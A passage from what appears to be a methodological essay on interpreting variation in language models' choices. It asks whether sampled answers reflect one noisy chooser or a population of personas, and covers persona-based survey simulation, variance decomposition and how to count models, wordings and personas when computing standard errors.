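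Variation in a model's choices can be informative even if the model fails to randomize when asked. People are bad at producing random sequences too, yet economists learn about preferences from how often people choose each option. Choice frequencies can carry information about how close two options are even if no one intended them to. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, the models' log odds changed with return and risk although the prompt didn't mention probabilities.

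Researchers have to check for each model whether the variation is informative. In Foster's game, with reasoning on and no tool, Gemini played Top 64 percent of the time at k = 4 and 99 percent at k = 8, where the prize for Top was twice as large. Its shares at k = 4 did not differ detectably between the 12 prompt versions, so the variation arose among replies to the same prompt. One would expect this pattern from a noisy chooser who cares about its own earnings. Nemotron's immediate answers varied even more, but its share of Top hardly changed with the prize. It chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labeled Z than when it was labeled W, so its choice frequencies mostly measured a preference for a letter.

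## One subject or a population of personas

A 60/40 split in a language model's answers may come from one noisy chooser or from a population of fixed types, 60 percent of whom always take option a. A bank that uses the model as an adviser would want a single chooser with little noise. A market researcher who questions the model instead of customers needs a population, because customers differ. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes a similar divide in psychology, where experimental researchers often treat variability as noise, while differential researchers study it as differences between people.

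In random-utility theory, the distribution of rankings can describe one person whose ranking changes from day to day, or many people with one fixed ranking each. Regularity and the Block–Marschak sums can't distinguish these cases because they use only the share of each option on each menu. Adding menus doesn't make the cases distinguishable if every choice comes from a separate conversation.

Pooled shares can also mislead in experiments with people. Foster notes that in laboratory games, subjects' combined choices are often close to the equilibrium mix while individual subjects depart from it.

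### Two choices by the same chooser

A researcher needs at least two choices from the same chooser to separate the two readings. Suppose each conversation contains two equivalent questions, such as two choices between a safe and a risky fund that differ only in the funds' names. A noisy chooser who picks the safe fund with probability 0.6, independently each time, gives matching answers with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent. In a population of fixed types, the two answers always match.

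Intermediate cases are possible too. Let θ be a chooser's own probability of taking a, and suppose θ has mean m and variance V across choosers. A chooser's two answers match with probability θ² + (1 − θ)². Averaging this over all choosers gives

P(match) = 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2V.

With m = 0.6, the match rate is 0.52 + 2V. V is 0 if all choosers are alike and 0.24 if they are all fixed types. A match rate of 70 percent would mean V is 0.09.

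The total variance of an answer, m(1 − m), is also 0.24. By the law of total variance, it is the sum of the average of θ(1 − θ) and V. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which examines models as substitutes for human evaluators, calls the first part individual stochasticity and the second population heterogeneity. When V is 0.09, differences between choosers account for 37.5 percent of the variance, and each chooser's own noise accounts for the rest.

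Listing order can make a single chooser look like a population. Suppose a model always picks the first option listed, and a researcher asks it to choose between options A and B twice in each conversation, listing A first in half of the conversations. If the researcher uses the same order for both questions in a conversation, the two answers always match, as they would if each conversation drew a persona with a fixed preference. Randomizing the order separately for each question lowers the match rate to 50 percent.

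### When the model can see its first answer

A person who answers two questions brings the same tastes and memories to both. Only the text of the conversation can carry information from a language model's first answer to its second. If the first answer is the single token "A", the researcher could have typed that "A" instead, and the network would perform the same calculation for the second question. This means that no hidden type persists from one answer to the next.

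The model may therefore give matching answers because it copies the letter, keeps its choices consistent, or treats the first answer as a clue to what kind of person is speaking. It may also avoid its earlier answer, as most of Foster's models did at even odds when their past choices were in the prompt. Avoidance can push the match rate below 52 percent. A population of independent choosers could not produce a rate that low, because V cannot be negative.

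Swapping the labels in the second question lets the researcher tell whether the model is repeating its choice or just copying the letter. To test for more than repetition, the researcher can instead ask a second question that is related to the first but not equivalent. For example, if people who choose the safe fund are also more likely to buy travel insurance, a realistic population of simulated people should show the same correlation.

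#### Fixing the persona first

A better design fixes the persona before the model makes any choice. The reason comes from a game of 20 questions discussed in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), in which the model is supposed to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it, but the model makes up its answers as it goes, keeping them consistent with the earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the model could avoid this by recording an object at the start, for example in a hidden monologue.

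The same remedy works for personas:

1. Have the model write a detailed description of a person, without mentioning the choices under study.
2. Save the text and put it at the start of several new conversations.
3. Ask one question in each of those conversations.
4. Repeat this with many descriptions.

The branches can't copy or avoid one another's answers, so any extra agreement between branches with the same description must come from the description. Pairs of branches with different descriptions are the control and should match about 52 percent of the time.

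Suppose a researcher collects 20 answers to the same question for each of 200 descriptions, and 60 percent of all the answers are a. The share of a has a variance of 0.05 across the 200 descriptions, some of which is sampling error. If p is the share for one description, the average of p(1 − p) is 0.24 − 0.05 = 0.19, and dividing by 19 (one less than the number of answers per description) gives a sampling variance of 0.01. The remaining 0.04 is the estimate of V. Differences between the described people would then account for one sixth of the total variance of 0.24, and two branches from the same description would match 60 percent of the time.

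The description has to be detailed for repeated runs to represent one person. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out that a few demographic traits fit many people. Two runs with the same short description may therefore reveal conflicting new traits, as two different people would. Kang and colleagues don't consider this a model error. They recommend adding each new trait to the text before asking further questions, or starting with a long life story.

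### One character, many characters or a population

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model is best understood as a simulator that can play any number of characters. On their account, the model maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, and narrows it as the conversation continues, without ever committing to one. They conclude that the simulator has no preferences of its own and that the model has no "true authentic voice". If so, a 60/40 split in sampled answers describes the characters that a prompt calls up, and another prompt could call up others.

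But their argument concerns base models, which have only learned to predict text. Kang and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. For a conversation c, the probability of a reply u is

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z stands for the speaker's identity and state of mind. The model behaves as if it first drew a speaker who fits the conversation and then drew a reply from that speaker. The equation doesn't settle which reading of a 60/40 split is right, though. It holds if 60 percent of the speakers always choose a, and also if every speaker chooses a with probability 0.6.

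Kang and colleagues argue that training a model to follow instructions gives it a single voice that depends much less on the conversation. They tested this on the base and instruction-trained versions of seven open-weight models. If a model reproduces the distribution of human text, human replies should be about as predictable to it as its own. The base models came close to this. The instruction-trained models' own replies were very predictable to them and human replies much less so, which suggests that they write in a narrower range of styles than people do. This is only evidence about language, and a model with one writing style could still make varied choices.

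If a commercial model has one voice, it is reasonable to treat it as one subject. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) treated each of two versions of ChatGPT this way, and suggested that a chatbot's variation might resemble that of one person answering repeatedly. They also concluded that the two versions had distinct personalities, because their scores on a standard personality questionnaire differed.

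#### Building a population

Other researchers simulate a human population by prompting a language model with descriptions of its members. Argyle and colleagues named this method silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They argued that GPT-3 had many biases rather than one, each tied to a different social group. A researcher could therefore give the model first-person backstories and combine the answers in the proportions of the real population, even if the training text overrepresented some groups.

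Argyle and colleagues took backstories from a 2016 survey of American voters. According to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), one of their studies used twelve items from each interview and had the model predict one from the respondent's other answers. The predictions agreed relatively well with the human data.

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) compare giving a language model a persona to doing economic theory, where an economist assigns preferences to an imaginary person and works out what that person would do. In a 2026 revision of the article, they asked GPT-4 whether it was unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They collected 100 answers at temperature 1 for each combination of four price rises and six political views, which ranged from socialist to libertarian.

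All 100 answers were the same for about half of the combinations. These personas are very close to fixed types, so the overall share of "unfair" answers depends mainly on how many socialists and libertarians the researcher includes. Silicon sampling takes the mix of personas from a survey. Without such a source, the overall share largely reflects the researcher's own assumption about the mix.

Horton and colleagues also gave models personas that cared about efficiency, equality or their own payoff. They found a mix of personas that matched human choices in simple games about dividing money. This mix then predicted human choices in more complicated games much better than a model without a persona did. They caution that this doesn't prove people come in these three types. The result also doesn't show that the types were present in the model's ordinary answers, because the researchers added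 them through the personas.

### Early comparisons with human samples

Mei and colleagues compared two versions of ChatGPT with 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. Each version completed a personality questionnaire and played every role in six economic games 30 times, in separate sessions. GPT-4's choices varied less than people's. For example, it offered exactly half every time it had money to divide. Both versions cooperated in more than three quarters of their opening moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, compared with 45 percent for people.

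Most people in the study by Mei and colleagues made each choice only once, so the spread in human answers comes from differences between people, while ChatGPT's spread comes from one chatbot answering repeatedly. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that a difference between the two distributions is therefore not informative. A University of Michigan article about the study nevertheless calls ChatGPT's preferences "much narrower than the human distribution" and treats this as a limitation. Any one person's repeated answers would probably also vary less than those of thousands of people. A fair test of ChatGPT as a single subject would compare it with people who played the same games many times.

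Their headline result, that GPT-4 passed a behavioural Turing test, is even less informative about diversity. The test drew one action from the chatbot and one from the human data, and the action more common among people won. Suppose 60 percent of people choose a and a chatbot always does. The chatbot wins 40 percent of the comparisons, ties the rest and never loses. Mei and colleagues note this property of the test. A chatbot can therefore pass by always choosing the most popular action, even though 1,000 copies of it would imitate 1,000 people very poorly.

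Studies of prompted personas soon also found too little variety. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) reviews several of them. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 gave the same answer almost every time to some nuanced social science questions. Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that simulated survey answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt. Boelaert and colleagues found in 2025 that models' survey answers were strongly biased and varied little within a topic, and the direction of the bias changed unpredictably between topics.

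### Personas that explain too much

Suchecki and Florès examined where variety is lost when models answer as personas. They gave two models descriptions of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each description included the person's country, personal values and other attributes. For each description, the models answered 15 attitude questions that the respondent had also answered.

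| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the description, relative to total human variance | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance explained by the description, as a share of the respondents' own variance | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Correlation with the expected human answer for that description | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | | 0.28 | 0.26 |
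| Effective number of dimensions in the 15 answers | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The description explained only 19 percent of the variance in people's answers, so people with the same description often answered quite differently. The models' answers followed the description two to three times as strongly. In terms of the earlier formula, the simulated respondents are too close to fixed types, because their answers vary too much between descriptions and too little among respondents who share one.

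Comparing the total variance of Gemini's answers with that of human answers would not reveal this problem. Dividing the first row of the table by the second implies that Gemini's answers had about 89 percent of the human variance, but the descriptions accounted for most of Gemini's variance and less than half of the human variance.

Sampling each persona repeatedly restored little of the missing variety. Variation between runs amounted to 12 percent of the human variance that the persona descriptions left unexplained. A higher temperature might increase this variation, but it would add independent noise to each answer, whereas a real person's unexplained views tend to persist from one question to the next.

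The correlations with individual people are low partly because the descriptions explain only 19.2 percent of the human variance. Even the best prediction from these attributes would correlate only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.192) with a person's answer. The models reached 0.28 and 0.26. Some human variance is also momentary noise, which can't be separated from lasting differences because each person answered once. If half of the human variance were noise, the descriptions would explain about 38 percent of the rest, still well below the figures for the models. Suchecki and Florès also found that the gap remained across a range of assumptions about human noise.

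The last row of the table measures how many independent patterns the answers contain. It would be 15 if the answers to the 15 questions were unrelated and equally variable, and 1 if a single trait determined them all. The models' lower figures suggest fewer traits shaped their answers. Personal values accounted for more than half of the explained variance for Gemini and about 70 percent for GPT-5-mini, compared with about a third for people. When Suchecki and Florès left the most influential attribute out of the description, the second most influential became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions.

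#### Matching a distribution and matching people

Some methods reproduce the distribution of human answers well. Suchecki and Florès describe work by Maier and colleagues, who asked models to react to personal-care products in free text and then converted the text into ratings. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the models' rankings of the products reached about 90 percent of the reliability of people answering twice, and the spread of the ratings was realistic. But the conversion turns each text into a distribution over ratings, so a realistic spread doesn't require a diverse set of simulated people.

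Reproducing whole sets of answers is harder. Kumagae and Kaneko measured how far each human respondent was from the nearest simulated one across all questions. Under their main settings, six language models covered the human respondents less well than a simple program that used no personas and drew each answer independently, at the rate humans gave it.

Accuracy for groups also does not carry over to individuals. In a study by C. Wang using the same European survey, adding a country to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, while accuracy for individuals stayed negligible. In 19 experiments by Peng and colleagues, the answers of simulated "twins" built from rich data about particular people correlated with those people's own answers at only about 0.2 on average. Silicon samples may therefore be useful for comparing broad groups,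 but they predict differences between people within a group poorly.

### How stable the default character is

A commercial model prompted without a persona still has a default manner and tendencies, which differ between models. In Horton and colleagues' money-division games, some models without personas usually chose the efficient division, while others tended to choose selfishly.

The default also changes with the situation. Mei and colleagues found that ChatGPT became more generous when they asked it to explain its choice or told it that someone was watching. Its choices also shifted after it had played the other role in a game. People react to such things too, so this doesn't rule out a stable character, but a share measured in one situation may not hold in another. Similarly, Ministral's estimated risk aversion fell by more than half when Buchanan and Foster reworded the prompt.

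Long conversations can also change the character. Shanahan and colleagues explain that the opening instructions describe the character only briefly, and that later exchanges can extend or overwrite it. Kang and colleagues cite studies that found personas drifting during a conversation. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who traced the uniformity of instruction-trained models to an "assistant axis" in their internal activity that persists even when the prompt assigns a persona. Such models may therefore struggle both to leave their default character completely and to keep an assigned one.

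Repeating a question in fresh conversations can't reveal drift, because every conversation starts at the same point. A researcher could instead ask the question after several different exchanges, some short and some long, and sample many answers after each. If the share of answers choosing each option varied little across these exchanges, that would be good evidence of a stable default.

### What 1,000 samples measure

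Sun and Zhang define a model's choice share as the share it would reach if the researcher repeated the same prompt forever. A thousand samples estimate that quantity well, but they all come from one model and one prompt, so they do not amount to 1,000 subjects. A researcher who wants to make a broader claim has to vary something else:

| Claim | What must vary | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| This model, with this prompt, chooses a 60 percent of the time | Only the random draws | Answers |
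| This model tends to choose a | Wordings, labels and listing orders | Versions of the prompt |
| A simulated population tends to choose a | Personas drawn from a defined population | Personas |
| Language models tend to choose a | Models | Independently developed models |
| People tend to choose a | Human subjects | People |

In Foster's data, a model's choices can depend heavily on the version of the prompt. With a $100 base prize and the multiplier k at 8, Gemma 4 played Left in 39.8 percent of its immediate answers as Column, but that share ranged from 2.5 to 97.5 percent across the 12 versions of the prompt. Differences between versions accounted for about 60 percent of the variance in these answers. Across the three open-weight models' immediate answers in the games with unequal prizes, Foster could reject a common choice probability for all 12 versions in 35 of 36 cases. This variation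 comes from letters and list positions, so it doesn't show a population of personas.

Personas drawn from a narrow source also support only limited claims. *Bias Cascade* (2026) tested simulated experiments by repeatedly drawing personas from one fixed pool. It warns that results might be stable because the personas in the pool vary little or because the model hardly responds to their differences.

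#### Dividing the variance

To separate the variance within a persona from the variance between personas, a researcher needs repeated answers from the same persona as well as answers from different personas. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) collected both for simulated Italian respondents, using a DeepSeek model and a scale from 1 to 10. The standard deviation was about 0.77 when one persona answered repeatedly and about 1.4 across personas. The study puts the standard deviation due to differences between personas at about 0.6, which is roughly 1.4 minus 0.77. It should be the square root of 1.4² − 0.77², or about 1.17, because variances add and standard deviations do not. Differences between personas therefore account for about 70 percent of the variance. Both corrected figures assume that the one repeated persona was as noisy as the others.

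The same approach extends to wordings and models. Suppose M models each answer W wordings for each of K personas, giving N answers in total. If the effects of models, wordings and personas simply add up, the variance of the overall share is

V(model)/M + V(wording)/W + V(persona)/K + V(answer)/N.

For example, if the overall share is 60 percent, the variance of 0.24 might consist of 0.02 between models, 0.03 between wordings, 0.05 between personas and 0.14 between repeated answers. With 5 models, 10 wordings, 20 personas and 10 answers to each combination, treating all 10,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The formula gives 9.8 points, about the same as for 25 independent answers.

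Doubling the number of answers to each combination leaves the standard error at 9.8 points, while doubling the number of models lowers it to 8.7. If the conclusions are only about these five models, V(model) drops out and the standard error is 7.4 points. The effects may not add up, because a wording may change one model's answers but not another's. A regression can include these interactions as further sources of variance, but five models are too few to estimate the variance between models accurately.

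Horton and colleagues followed this logic in a simulated hiring experiment. They ran 24 scenarios five times each on 43 models, which produced about 5,160 answers, and clustered their standard errors by model. The sample size for a claim about language models in general is therefore 43.

Even 43 may be too high, because different models learn from similar text and can give similar answers. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) compared the texts that sixteen models wrote about cases with no single correct answer. It used an index of diversity that equals 1 when all the texts are identical. The sixteen models scored 1.69, while one model run sixteen times scored 1.43 on average. This comparison somewhat understates the diversity that the other models added, because the order of the options in the prompt also varied across the single model's runs. The index measures wording rather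 than choices, but a researcher who samples several models should check how closely their choices agree before counting each model as a separate subject.
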